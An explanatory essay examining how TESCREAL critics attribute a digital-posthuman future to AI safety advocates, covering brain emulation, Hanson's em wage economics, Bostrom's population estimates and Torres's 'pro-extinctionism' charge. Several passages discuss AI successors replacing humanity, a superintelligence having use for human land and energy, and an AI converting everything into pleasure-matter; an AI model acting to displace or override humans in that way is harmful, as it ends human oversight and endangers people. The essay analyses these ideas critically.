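# How TESCREAL critics attribute a brain-emulation future to AI safety advocates

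## Brain emulation, digital people and the critics' charge

TESCREAL is an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres proposed in 2023 for seven movements they treat as one bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres hold that the bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual work people do. They also say the movements share a vision of the future in which digital posthumans replace or outnumber biological humans. They attribute this vision to many AI safety advocates, who work or campaign to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. However, the writings in dispute describe several different futures: people move into computers to go on living, copied workers compete for pay, or computers run minds that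 never had a body.

### Emulations, ems, digital people and posthumans

Whole brain emulation means a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a research roadmap for it, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roadmap's distinction between emulating a brain and simulating one. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The 2025 report's example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory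 or report that it had none.

To build an emulation, researchers would have to record a living brain's activity, map its wiring and fit a computer model to both. Mapping the wiring at present means slicing the dead brain into sections tens of nanometres thick. No laboratory has yet done all this for any animal. After a new wiring map of the fruit fly led to many social media posts about virtual flies playing video games, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

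Suppose a dying woman pays a clinic to scan her brain so that she can go on living in a computer. If the procedure works, the result is a single whole brain emulation with no job. She is also a digital person, the broader term for any person-like mind that runs on a computer.

Suppose a company emulates a lawyer, makes a million copies and rents them out by the hour. The economist Robin Hanson calls a working brain emulation an "em". In an em economy, copied ems do most of the work and compete on price. The dying woman also counts as an em, but she could exist without an em economy.

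A digital person need not be an em. Without scanning a brain, engineers might one day train a mind that remembers, plans and cares about things much as people do. A posthuman is a descendant or successor of humans, biological or digital, with capacities far beyond ours. A woman whose edited genes let her live for a thousand years would be posthuman, but the uploaded patient may not be if she is no cleverer than before.

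### Why cheap copying pushes wages toward subsistence

Skilled workers earn well because they are scarce, and they are scarce partly because it takes a couple of decades to raise and train one. Copying an emulated worker would remove that delay.

Human contract lawyers charge $100 an hour. Two rival firms each spend $1 million to train one emulated lawyer and then copy it. A copy costs $2 an hour in rented hardware and electricity and works 5,000 hours before the firm retires it. Clients have only so much work worth $100 an hour, so the firms must cut their price to sell the extra hours.

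| Copies each firm runs | Wage per hour | Running cost | Training cost per hour | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $2 | $20 | $78 |
| 1,000 | $40 | $2 | $0.20 | $37.80 |
| 100,000 | $8 | $2 | under 1 cent | about $6 |
| 1,000,000 | just over $2 | $2 | under 1 cent | almost nothing |

As long as the wage exceeds the cost of running a copy, each extra copy makes money, and neither firm can afford to stop copying while the other continues. The copying ends when the wage drops to about $2 an hour, the subsistence wage, which only covers the cost of keeping the worker running. If the wage fell to $1.50, the firms would lose money every hour and switch some copies off, and the wage would rise again. A human lawyer who needs $15 an hour for food and rent cannot live on $2.

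Hanson gave Gizmodo the general rule. In symbols, with the hours each copy works written out, it comes to

*w* ≈ *h* + *T* / (*n* × *L*) + *p*

where *w* is the hourly wage, *h* the hourly cost of hardware, *T* the cost of training an em for the job, *n* the number of trained copies and *L* the hours each one works. The last term, *p*, is whatever extra payoff it takes to bring two productive ems into competition for the same job. The example sets *p* at zero. It matters because a firm with the only trained lawyer could hold back its copies and keep the price up. As *n* grows, the training term shrinks to almost nothing and hardware sets the wage.

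Hanson's rule depends on people being able to "make lots of em computers fast". If computers were scarce, pay would stay well above $2 and the difference would go to whoever owned the machines. A legal cap on copying would also hold wages up, and Hanson agreed in the same interview that minimum-wage laws could too. Reluctant workers are less of an obstacle, since a firm that can copy a lawyer a million times needs only one or two willing ones.

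Economists call such a situation Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. A review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* on the economics site Econlib calls Malthus's model "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but suggests that it would finally apply to minds that can be copied like software. The book's opening summary describes ems working most of the time for near-subsistence wages while humans live comfortably on the margins of em society. A reader can accept the wage argument and still find this outcome appalling.

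### The seven movements and the people in the dispute

Torres and Gebru went through the acronym letter by letter at a 2023 event, whose transcript appeared as Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, offers a rival set of definitions. Between them they yield roughly this list:

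- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up in the early 1990s around Max More's Extropy Institute.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that humans will build a superhuman intelligence, perhaps one that rapidly improves itself.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel set out, adds the settlement of space and the re-engineering of the universe itself.
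- Rationalism is the outlook of the community around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Brennan and Torres define the TESCREAL ideologies differently in ways that matter for a digital future. Brennan puts the creation of "posthuman" minds under extropianism and calls cosmism a near-synonym, so on that reading most of the seven ideologies don't include this aim by definition. Torres defines longtermism much more strongly, as the view that the value of present actions depends "almost entirely" on their far-future effects. Someone can consider the far future one important consideration among others without accepting that view.

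Gebru works on algorithmic bias. She co-founded Black in AI and founded the research institute DAIR to counter the large technology companies' influence on the field. Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, spent years in the longtermist movement and also identified as a transhumanist and an effective altruist. Torres told Gebru at the event that they left the movement because they had read scholars who were not white men, found the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than they had hoped, and studied utopian movements that turned violent.

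Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, founded and ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Torres uses him to explain why the critics needed an acronym, since writing out such connections for one person after another had made their draft unmanageable. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expects the singularity, works closely with Goertzel, has ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. These connections are good evidence of the range of Bostrom's own involvement, but much weaker evidence about an effective altruist who has never read him.

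At a talk on the economics of emulation, the moderator introduced Hanson as a professor at George Mason University, a research associate at Bostrom's institute and a regular blogger at Overcoming Bias. Hanson had earlier spent nine years on artificial intelligence and related research at Lockheed and NASA.

### What the critics allege

Gebru and Torres's joint paper makes a larger argument about eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, traces the motivation for AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. The claim about a digital future is one part of that argument, and the critics stated it plainly at the Truthdig event. Torres divided the bundle into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and "doomers", who think it is likely. According to Torres, both camps imagine humanity "becoming digital, eventually colonizing space".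 Torres said longtermists care about AGI because getting it right would allow "enormous numbers of future digital people spread throughout the universe". Gebru said Goertzel wants AGI in order to create "post-humans that are not even human".

The critics' charge covers AI safety advocates because it includes the doomers. Torres's leading example of a doomer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community and wants AI research to stop indefinitely. DAIR's page also quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". On this view, someone can campaign to prevent AGI and still want much the same future as the accelerationists.

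The quoted sentences contain nothing about emulation or wages. "Digital people" includes minds that weren't copied from a brain, so the phrase alone is not evidence that anyone wants an em economy. Biological humanity could also survive alongside huge numbers of digital people, so the accusation that humans would be outnumbered and the accusation that they would be replaced need separate evidence.

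To infer a shared goal among AI safety advocates from published writings, a critic has to choose texts from a very large literature, read a calculation or forecast in them as a statement of what the author wants, and treat that author as speaking for a group. The argument can fail at any of these steps even if the others are sound.

An estimate of how many digital people the universe could hold describes what is possible. It gives a reason to create them only when combined with a further premise, such as that more happy lives always make a better world. Torres supplies such a premise by tracing a utilitarian concern with maximising value through the whole TESCREAL bundle, where it has been influential. But Torres also grants that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Critics who attribute the goal to a particular author therefore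 need to find the premise in that author's own work.

Brennan's main complaint is that Torres attributes individual authors' views to a whole group, treating everyone who believes one of these ideas as believing all the rest, although an effective altruist may well worry about AI and reject transhumanism. But Brennan concedes a substantial point to the critics, that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who disagree bitterly over whether to stop AI, both assume that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars". Gebru and Torres acknowledge in their paper that not everyone who pursues AGI subscribes to these worldviews, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Their claim is about what drives the race, which leaves open how many of the people in it share the vision.

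### Three stances and four checks

A writer can take at least three stances toward a future: forecasting it, endorsing it or warning against it. "Copied lawyers will drive legal fees down to the price of electricity" is a forecast. Adding "and that would be good" makes it an endorsement. "Parliament should forbid the copying before it starts" is a warning. These stances can be combined, and warnings usually contain a forecast, since few people campaign against something they think will never happen. A critic who quotes only the forecast from a warning can therefore make an opponent of an economy of brain emulations look like an advocate of it.

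Four checks help to sort the cases. The wording check is whether the quotation matches the original and whether the critic cut anything. The context check is whether the surrounding passage shows the author stating a view, reporting someone else's or working through a hypothetical. The stance check is which of the three stances the author took. The last check is how many people the quotation is supposed to represent, and whether there is evidence that they agree, such as a survey or a statement that an organisation adopted.

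Thought experiments make the context check difficult. At the Truthdig event, Torres described a blog post in which Yudkowsky asks which is worse, fifty years of torture for one person or a barely noticeable eye irritation for an unfathomable number of people. Torres presented choosing the torture, which the arithmetic favours, as typical of a robotic way of thinking. Brennan replies that moral philosophers invent such cases to find where their principles conflict with their intuitions, and that they mostly ignore the results once they leave the classroom. But Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, so the fact that a passage is a thought experiment does not settle what its author would do.

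A mundane example shows how an accurate quotation can mislead. A regional planner writes, "The valley's last school will close by 2040." A campaigner copies the sentence onto a leaflet under the heading "Officials who want our school shut". The wording is accurate, but the heading misrepresents the planner's view, because the planner made a forecast and said nothing in favour of closure. If the leaflet also claimed that "the planning office" wants the school shut, the campaigner would need evidence of the colleagues' views as well as the planner's.

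## Which texts the critics cite for a digital future

Gebru and Torres published their joint paper in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, after presenting much of its argument in talks and interviews the year before. In the abstract, which DAIR reproduces, they accuse the movement to build AGI of discriminatory attitudes, harming marginalized groups and centralizing power. They do not mention digital people there, but they describe a digital future when they define the seven ideologies.

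For cosmism they cite Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). According to Globaia's summary of the paper for general readers, Goertzel predicts that uploading and conscious machines will let people who "choose to leave biology behind" live indefinitely. A manifesto sets out what its author wants, so this counts as an endorsement. But Goertzel is describing a choice, and people who preferred to keep their bodies presumably could. His prediction is good evidence that a prominent cosmist wants some people to become digital, but poor evidence that he wants biological humans gone, and it isn't evidence of what anyone else wants. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Goertzel "wasn't super influential in my space" before she read him for the paper.

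The large populations come from longtermism, for which the citation is Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 possible digital people. Globaia also lists works that have less to do with computers. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, expects humans to merge with machines, which need not mean leaving the body. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill write that "we may simply ignore" the effects of an action in its first hundred years, a claim that doesn't depend on whether future people are digital. The paper's digital future therefore combines one author's uploading programme with another's population estimate, and the paper attributes the combination to the ideologies behind the AGI race. Globaia's note on the paper adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas.

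### Simulated people and the reason for making them

In 2023 Torres gave a fuller account to Esther Menhard, a journalist at the German site netzpolitik.org, in *An odd and peculiar ideology*. According to Torres, longtermism began when some effective altruists read Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and saw how many people the future might hold. Torres started the count with biological humans. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people would live on Earth if humanity lasted ten million years at a steady population. Settling space would raise the number enormously, and simulating people on computers would raise it again, because a given volume can hold more digital people than biological ones. Torres said that for Bostrom this was "the whole reason" to simulate people.

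Torres said that longtermists turn such a number into a reason for creating people by drawing on the kind of utilitarianism in which we should maximise the total value in the universe. Suppose ten people each have five units of happiness, for a total of fifty. Making each person one unit happier raises the total to sixty, while adding ninety more people with five units each raises it to five hundred. If a computer can house a thousand digital people in the space that one biological person needs, then under this theory the computer is the better use of the space, provided that the digital people are conscious and happy.

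Torres objected that this treats people as containers for value. In their view, happiness matters because it is good for somebody, and a person who never exists misses nothing. This is a serious objection to total utilitarianism, and philosophers also raise it outside debates about computers. It doesn't show how many longtermists are total utilitarians. Torres called total utilitarianism the most influential form of utilitarianism among longtermists, but gave Menhard no figures.

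When Menhard asked how digital people would be born or exist, Torres replied that longtermists usually say only that such people would be happy. As for whether they would have life cycles like ours, Torres said "there's no details about that". Torres also doubted that consciousness could exist outside biological tissue.

At the Truthdig event a few months later, Torres gave the figure of 10^58 as "one estimate", without naming its author, and said that longtermists regard it as conservative. Torres attributed the goal to longtermists in that part of the talk, but had attributed it to the whole bundle a few minutes earlier. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay for the same Truthdig series, Torres traces "AI boosters and doomers" to common origins in the seven ideologies. Mollie Gleiberman makes a narrower argument in the working paper *Doing Transhumanism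 Better* (2023), claiming that effective altruism has carried a transhumanist agenda from the start behind its public work on poverty. If Gleiberman is right, we learn something about the movement's founders and priorities, but not whether they want uploads, simulations or longer-lived bodies.

### From philosophers to executives

Critics wrote about technology executives from the beginning, but in 2023 they presented them mostly as readers and funders of other people's ideas. Menhard introduced longtermism as the school of thought of Elon Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, and Torres quoted Musk's remark that it was a "close match for my philosophy". The ideas themselves came from Bostrom. By April 2024 Torres was writing for Truthdig about how "Silicon Valley billionaires" muddle public discussion of human extinction. In July 2025 the British magazine Tribune relied on Torres to explain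 what the "titans of tech" really believe, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025). R.U. Sirius named the same group in the title of an interview, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) shares at least their subject, since the introduction to *Why We Must Abolish Silicon Valley and the Technofascists* (Ali, Liu and Becker, 2026) describes Becker's work as a study of what the valley's billionaires believe.

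The critics' evidence changed along with their target. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), an article for Tech Policy Press, relies on interviews, a business deal, a symposium and a song by the musician Grimes about wanting to be software. It also introduces the term "digital eugenicists", which Torres defines as people who "want to do away with biology altogether", either by uploading human minds or by building AI systems that replace us.

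The article's main example of uploading is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He has arranged for a startup, Nectome, to preserve his brain when he dies, in the hope that someone will later upload it. Like the dying woman who pays a clinic to scan her brain, he wants to go on living, and whether his neighbours stay biological makes no difference to that goal. The arrangement does not show that he wants to do away with biology.

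The texts on AI successors are much stronger. Torres says Google's co-founder Larry Page sees digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. In June 2025, the market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco on the "Worthy Successor", which he defines as a posthuman intelligence so valuable that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government". The philosopher Derek Shiller goes furthest, arguing that resources are finite, that artificial creatures could one day get better lives out of them than humans do, and that when this happens we should "engineer our extinction" to make room.

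Shiller states both the comparison of value between humans and digital beings and the conclusion he draws from it, so critics don't have to supply a missing premise. He recommends human extinction only if the comparison favors digital beings, which it might never do. It is still wrong to say that nobody in this debate recommends replacing humans with digital beings.

Torres concludes that views like Shiller's are "closer to the mainstream" than to the fringe in Silicon Valley. The evidence is a remark by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people, and Faggella's own report that founders and researchers from the leading laboratories came to his event. Lanier is well placed to hear such talk, but he did not count the people who hold this view, and people go to symposia for many reasons, so neither account shows how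 many agree with Shiller. Of the figures Torres lists as supporters, Eliezer Yudkowsky is the only one known mainly for warning about AI, and the sentence Torres quotes from him is conditional.

### What Torres means by pro-extinctionism

Torres calls all these views "pro-extinctionism", the position that some kind of successor should replace the human species. The word sounds like an insult, and most of the people Torres applies it to say they oppose human extinction. Torres replies that they use "human" and "extinction" in unusual ways.

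Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. If every *Homo sapiens* died in 2300 while a civilisation of uploaded minds carried on, that would be terminal but not final extinction, and a person who counts the uploads as human could say that humanity had survived. Torres argues that many transhumanists care only about preventing final extinction, so most listeners mistake their warnings about "human extinction" for a commitment to preserving our species.

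The distinction is useful because it helps readers ask anyone who campaigns against extinction a fair question, which is whether it would be acceptable for our species to die out if digital successors lived on. Some people who define humanity broadly may still say no, because valuing digital successors doesn't stop them from caring about *Homo sapiens*.

By October 2026 Torres had split the position further, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026). The journalist Sigal Samuel had written in Vox about AI successionists, who think we should hand the world over to AI even if we go extinct. Torres complained that the label hid a more common group, who dislike the idea of AI displacing us "like an invasive species" and would rather become digital beings themselves. For this group, an ideal outcome is a superintelligence that helps its builders merge with machines and upload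 their minds. The distinction is between digital beings with no descent from us taking over and our own lineage changing into something else.

Torres says that pro-extinctionism of either kind has two steps. People create or become a posthuman species, which then replaces humanity. Torres grants that someone can accept the first step and reject the second, and calls this the coexistence view, but considers it hopeless. Torres argues that posthumans would outclass us technologically, economically and politically, while we used up resources that they could put to purposes they thought better. "Why on Earth would posthumanity keep us around," Torres asks, if we were useless and in the way?

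This worry is reasonable, and it closely resembles the one AI safety advocates have about superintelligence. A being far more capable than us could have a use for our land and energy, and nothing guarantees that it would spare us. Whether it did would depend on its values. People keep nature reserves on land they could farm, and Torres gives no reason why posthumans could not similarly value living alongside their ancestors.

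Even if Torres is right that coexistence would lead to human extinction, it would be a mistake to conclude that its advocates want extinction. Torres makes this mistake with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They say that he "would probably never publicly say" that our species should die out, but they still include him among their examples of pro-extinctionists because they think extinction would follow from what he does say.

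Torres's account of Amodei's view also became more definite. Torres quotes Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which says that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and notes that Amodei sees risks in this. Four weeks later, *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), an appeal to journalists, cites the same essay for the claim that superintelligence will enable us to upload our minds within three to eight years. Neither version includes the claim that everybody should upload.

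Torres had also extended the charge to a whole field in *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026), arguing that the ultimate aims of AI safety "as traditionally conceived" are broadly pro-extinctionist. In Torres's reading, Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. Torres defines AI alignment as the problem of making sure that a superintelligence doesn't cause an existential catastrophe, and concludes that an aligned superintelligence is one that brings the utopia about.

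The conclusion follows only for researchers who define both terms this way. At the 2023 Truthdig event, Torres explained alignment more simply, saying that an aligned AGI "does what we say". Such a system could also obey an instruction to leave biological humanity alone. Working on alignment in this sense does not commit a researcher to a digital utopia, even if the founders of the field were committed to one.

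*Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review, discusses a book that pleads for an end to the race to superintelligence. Torres writes that the book's content is less interesting than "what it leaves out", namely its authors' hopes for a posthuman species and a universe full of "digital space brains". This poses a similar difficulty, because readers can't tell from the book whether its authors hold those hopes. Authors do leave out things that would put readers off, but the case has to rest on what these authors wrote elsewhere.

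Torres also draws on their own memory. They were active in the movement from 2009 to 2019, and in *The Media Is Failing Us* they tell journalists that they then held the worldview they describe. This deserves weight, since an insider hears things that people don't publish. It is strongest as evidence about Torres and their circle in the 2010s, because a great many people have joined AI safety since.

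In the same piece, Torres says "TESCREAL" is now best understood as a name for the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley. On social media, they define a "TESCREAList" as someone who accepts that worldview. In 2023 the letters stood for seven movements, and every effective altruist counted as part of the bundle. Under the new definition, an effective altruist who finds the digital future repellent isn't a TESCREAList. The change answers part of Ozy Brennan's complaint that Torres attributes individuals' views to whole groups, but it also makes the claim that TESCREALists want a posthuman future true by definition, so that claim can no longer serve as evidence about effective altruists or AI safety advocates.

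Legislators may soon hear these claims too. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), written just after the American midterm elections, Torres announced that they were founding an anti-TESCREAL institute and hoped to influence young progressives entering Congress.

### How an editor made Peter Thiel digital

A summary can easily attribute more to a critic than the critic claimed, as the case of the investor Peter Thiel shows. In a 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated at length and then said yes. Later, discussing uploading, he said, "I'd rather have my body." Torres reported the exchange in July 2025 and, because of that preference, did not classify Thiel as a supporter of digital eugenics. In their view, he is a biological transhumanist who wants an immortal and radically altered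 body.

In November 2025 the magazine Jacobin published an interview with Torres, *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (Torres, 2025). The editor's summary under the headline includes Thiel among the believers: "From Peter Thiel to Elon Musk, many are adherents" of a worldview in which it is progress for digital posthumans to replace humans. But in the interview, which ZNetwork reprinted in full, Torres tells the journalist Doug Henwood that Thiel "wants to keep his body" and does not want to become a digital being, which Torres says makes him unusual in Silicon Valley.

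The editor had some basis for the accusation. Torres does call Thiel a pro-extinctionist, and tells Henwood that Thiel's hesitation reflected that worldview, although Thiel finally answered yes. But the summary added the word "digital", which made Thiel, who wants to keep his body, appear to advocate leaving bodies behind. Jacobin put the interview behind a paywall but not the summary, so readers without a subscription see the claim without the interview that corrects it.

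### What kind of digital future the critics have in mind

The table sets out the publications in order of date. "AI successors" means artificial minds that nobody copied from a brain.

| Publication | Works or statements cited | Future named | Who is said to want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menhard's interview with Torres, 2023 | Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* | Simulated populations | Longtermists |
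| Truthdig event, 2023 | Goertzel on AGI; an unattributed estimate of 10^58 people | Becoming digital; digital people across space | Longtermists; both camps in the AI debate |
| First Monday paper, 2024, as summarised by Globaia | Goertzel's manifesto; Bostrom's estimate | Uploading; simulated populations; AI successors | The ideologies behind the AGI race |
| Torres in Tech Policy Press, July 2025 | Altman's deal with Nectome; Page, Faggella, Shiller and Yudkowsky | Uploading; AI successors | "Digital eugenicists" in Silicon Valley |
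| Jacobin interview, November 2025, in ZNetwork's reprint | A post by Musk; unnamed "leading figures" | All three | Silicon Valley leaders |
| Torres, 6 October 2026 | Altman, Amodei, Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Mainly merging and uploading | Most "TESCREALists" |
| Torres, 2 November 2026 | *Astronomical Waste*; a paper by Toby Newberry on how many lives the future holds; Musk and Amodei | Simulated populations; uploading | Silicon Valley's dominant worldview |

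The third column does not include em labour. In these publications, the critics describe digital people as immortal, numerous, happy or powerful, but not as copied workers who compete for pay. They also do not cite *The Age of Em* for the digital future.

An em economy and a simulated utopia can both end with trillions of minds on computers, but for different reasons. A utilitarian adds digital people because each happy life raises total happiness, and stops when matter and energy run out. A firm keeps adding ems because the copies are profitable, until wages fall to subsistence. If each had a computer with room for a thousand minds, the firm would fill it with copies of its most profitable lawyer, whether or not the lawyer enjoyed the work. The utilitarian would replace a miserable lawyer with someone happier, even if that person did nothing useful.

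A total utilitarian might decide that brain emulations on subsistence wages still have lives worth living, and that an economy which makes trillions of them is therefore good. To make that accusation, a critic would need to find somebody who argues this way, and the works in the table are about something else.

Torres comes closest to the subject when discussing uploads in 2025. They point out that anyone could copy and paste an uploaded mind. Hanson derives falling wages from this fact, but Torres uses it to make an argument about personal identity. If there were two copies of you and one died, you would be alive and dead at once, which is absurd, so the copies can't both be you. Torres concludes that selves cannot be duplicated and that nobody could survive by uploading. The argument has a gap, since it works more clearly against two copies than against a single upload with no other copy.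 Torres is also discussing whether Altman would survive being uploaded, and doesn't address what his upload could earn.

In the futures the critics describe, digital minds work to build the utopia, and nobody copies workers to undercut other workers. Torres tells Henwood, in ZNetwork's text, that believers expect superintelligence to be a "super-engineer" that will cure ageing and settle space. Some digital beings would occupy robot bodies, colonise the galaxy and build "planet-sized computers" on which others could live in virtual worlds. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes a scenario called *AI 2040* in which people hand all power to trustworthy AI systems that run the world for them.

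Gebru cares a great deal about wages and exploitation, but her concern is for workers who are alive now. At the Truthdig event she spoke of artists whose work AI companies take without consent, and of Kenyans who filtered ChatGPT's output. One of the Kenyans said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. She complains that talk of a cosmic future distracts from these people, and talk of an economy of emulated lawyers would do the same.

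Torres's answer to Menhard in 2023, that there are no details about how digital people would live, supports the same conclusion. Hanson had by then published a book about how ems might work, earn and spend their time, so Torres probably either didn't have it in mind or thought that Hanson's ems had nothing to do with longtermism. So a defender of effective altruism who protests that nobody wants armies of copied workers on subsistence wages is answering a charge that Gebru and Torres do not make in these texts.

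## Bostrom's count of future digital people, and how critics use it

Critics of the TESCREAL bundle repeat three population figures from Nick Bostrom: 10^23 (a one followed by 23 zeros), 10^38 and 10^58. These figures measure different quantities, though they look like ever larger estimates of the same one. The two smaller ones are the number of people who could be alive at once in one cluster of galaxies, while 10^58 is the total number of lives that a much larger region could support over tens of billions of years.

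### Stars, computers and brains

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many possible lives humanity loses for every century it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He put the number of stars there at 10^13. If an average star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^13 × 10^10 = 10^23 of them at once.

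Computing power limits the number of digital people. Robert Bradbury had estimated in a manuscript that computers built around a star could perform 10^42 operations per second. Bostrom put the brain's processing power at 10^17 operations per second or less, and thought that simulating a convincing environment would not require much more. One star could then run 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 people, and 10^13 stars could run 10^38. If each person lives for a century, that is 10^38 lives per century.

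Bostrom set aside a larger estimate by Milan Ćirković, who had put the loss at 10^46 lives per century or more, because no known technology could come close to using all the resources that estimate included.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about the dangers of machines far cleverer than people, Bostrom widened the region to everything our descendants could ever reach. The LessWrong post *How big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the calculation. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest too far away. At 99% of the speed of light, they could reach about 2 × 10^20. A Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, around each star would power computers that use almost as little energy per operation as physics allows. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, gives the result as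 at least 10^85 operations, enough for 10^58 emulated lives.

| Step | Virgo Supercluster (2003) | Accessible universe (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | about 10^20 |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^47 |
| Operations per second per brain | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| People alive at once | 10^38 | about 10^49 |
| Period | one century | 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years |
| Lives in that period | 10^38 | 10^58 |

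The figure of 10^49 follows from Bostrom's inputs, though he does not give it himself. The table also shows why the 2014 total is 10^20 times the 2003 one. The larger region accounts for a factor of 10^7. Better computers, partly offset by a higher estimate of the computation each brain needs, account for 10^4. The remaining 10^9 comes from counting all the centuries instead of one.

Torres told Menhard that the future population could be "10^38 in the Virgo supercluster, 10^58 in the universe as a whole", which therefore compares the number of people alive at one time with the number who would ever live. On Bostrom's assumptions, the accessible universe would hold about 10^11 times as many people as the supercluster at any one moment, not 10^20 times as many, as the two figures imply. The mistake is easy to make in an interview and doesn't affect Torres's moral objection, but it misleads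 readers about what 10^58 measures.

The figures fit the accusation that digital people would outnumber biological humans, but not that they would replace them. Leaving the Sun to biological humans would reduce the supercluster's digital population by one part in ten trillion. Later in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI concluding that it should convert everything, including us, into matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. He suggests setting aside a small preserve, perhaps the whole Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive. But he hopes they might develop there into "beatific posthuman spirits", so even this preserve would not keep *Homo sapiens* as it is.

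### What a utilitarian loses by waiting

Bostrom uses the figures to estimate that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^29 potential digital lives, or more than 10^13 if everyone is biological. He rejects the conclusion that utilitarians should therefore develop technology as fast as possible, because going fast could increase the risk that humanity never settles space at all.

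If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, raising the chance of settling it by one percentage point is worth one per cent of that time, or ten million years. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to ten million years for that extra safety. Bostrom puts the acceptable delay at over ten million years because galaxies last for billions of years.

The number of people per star cancels out of this comparison, because the same population would enjoy both the extra safety and the extra years. Safety is therefore worth more than speed by the same factor whether the supercluster would hold 10^23 biological people or 10^38 digital ones. Population size matters only when a utilitarian compares preventing extinction with something else, such as curing malaria. Even then, Bostrom says the exact numbers are unimportant as long as they are huge, and he offers the biological count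 to readers who doubt the digital one.

Bostrom attaches several conditions to his conclusion. The future lives must be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people think lives today are. Each person's welfare must count in full however many other happy people there are, and welfare in the distant future must count as much as welfare now. Someone who values friendship or noble character as well as pleasure can accept these conditions. Bostrom thinks the conclusion still holds if they are loosened somewhat, for instance by discounting the future slightly or giving some weight to diversity, which might increase more and more slowly as the population grows.

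Bostrom also considers utilitarians who think we have obligations only to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, someone we never create loses nothing, which is close to Torres's objection to treating people as containers for value. Extinction would still cut about forty years from each of the six billion lives of 2003. Bostrom compares this loss to poverty, hunger and disease, and says that such a utilitarian should treat extinction as a very important concern but not a completely dominating one.

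But this changes if some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy a settled universe. Bostrom argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about one per cent. A utilitarian who cares only about existing people then has a strong reason to hurry, because everyone who dies of old age in the meantime misses out. That utilitarian must weigh speed against safety.

Torres told Menhard that a longtermist vision drives much of the research at OpenAI and DeepMind. But the case for speed in *Astronomical Waste* depends on the view that we owe nothing to the 10^38 potential people. A researcher who races to build AGI in the hope of living forever is closer to this view than to total utilitarianism. Longtermists have also mostly stopped complaining about delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to argue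 for longtermism typically mean the loss from failing to expand into space, or from expanding badly.

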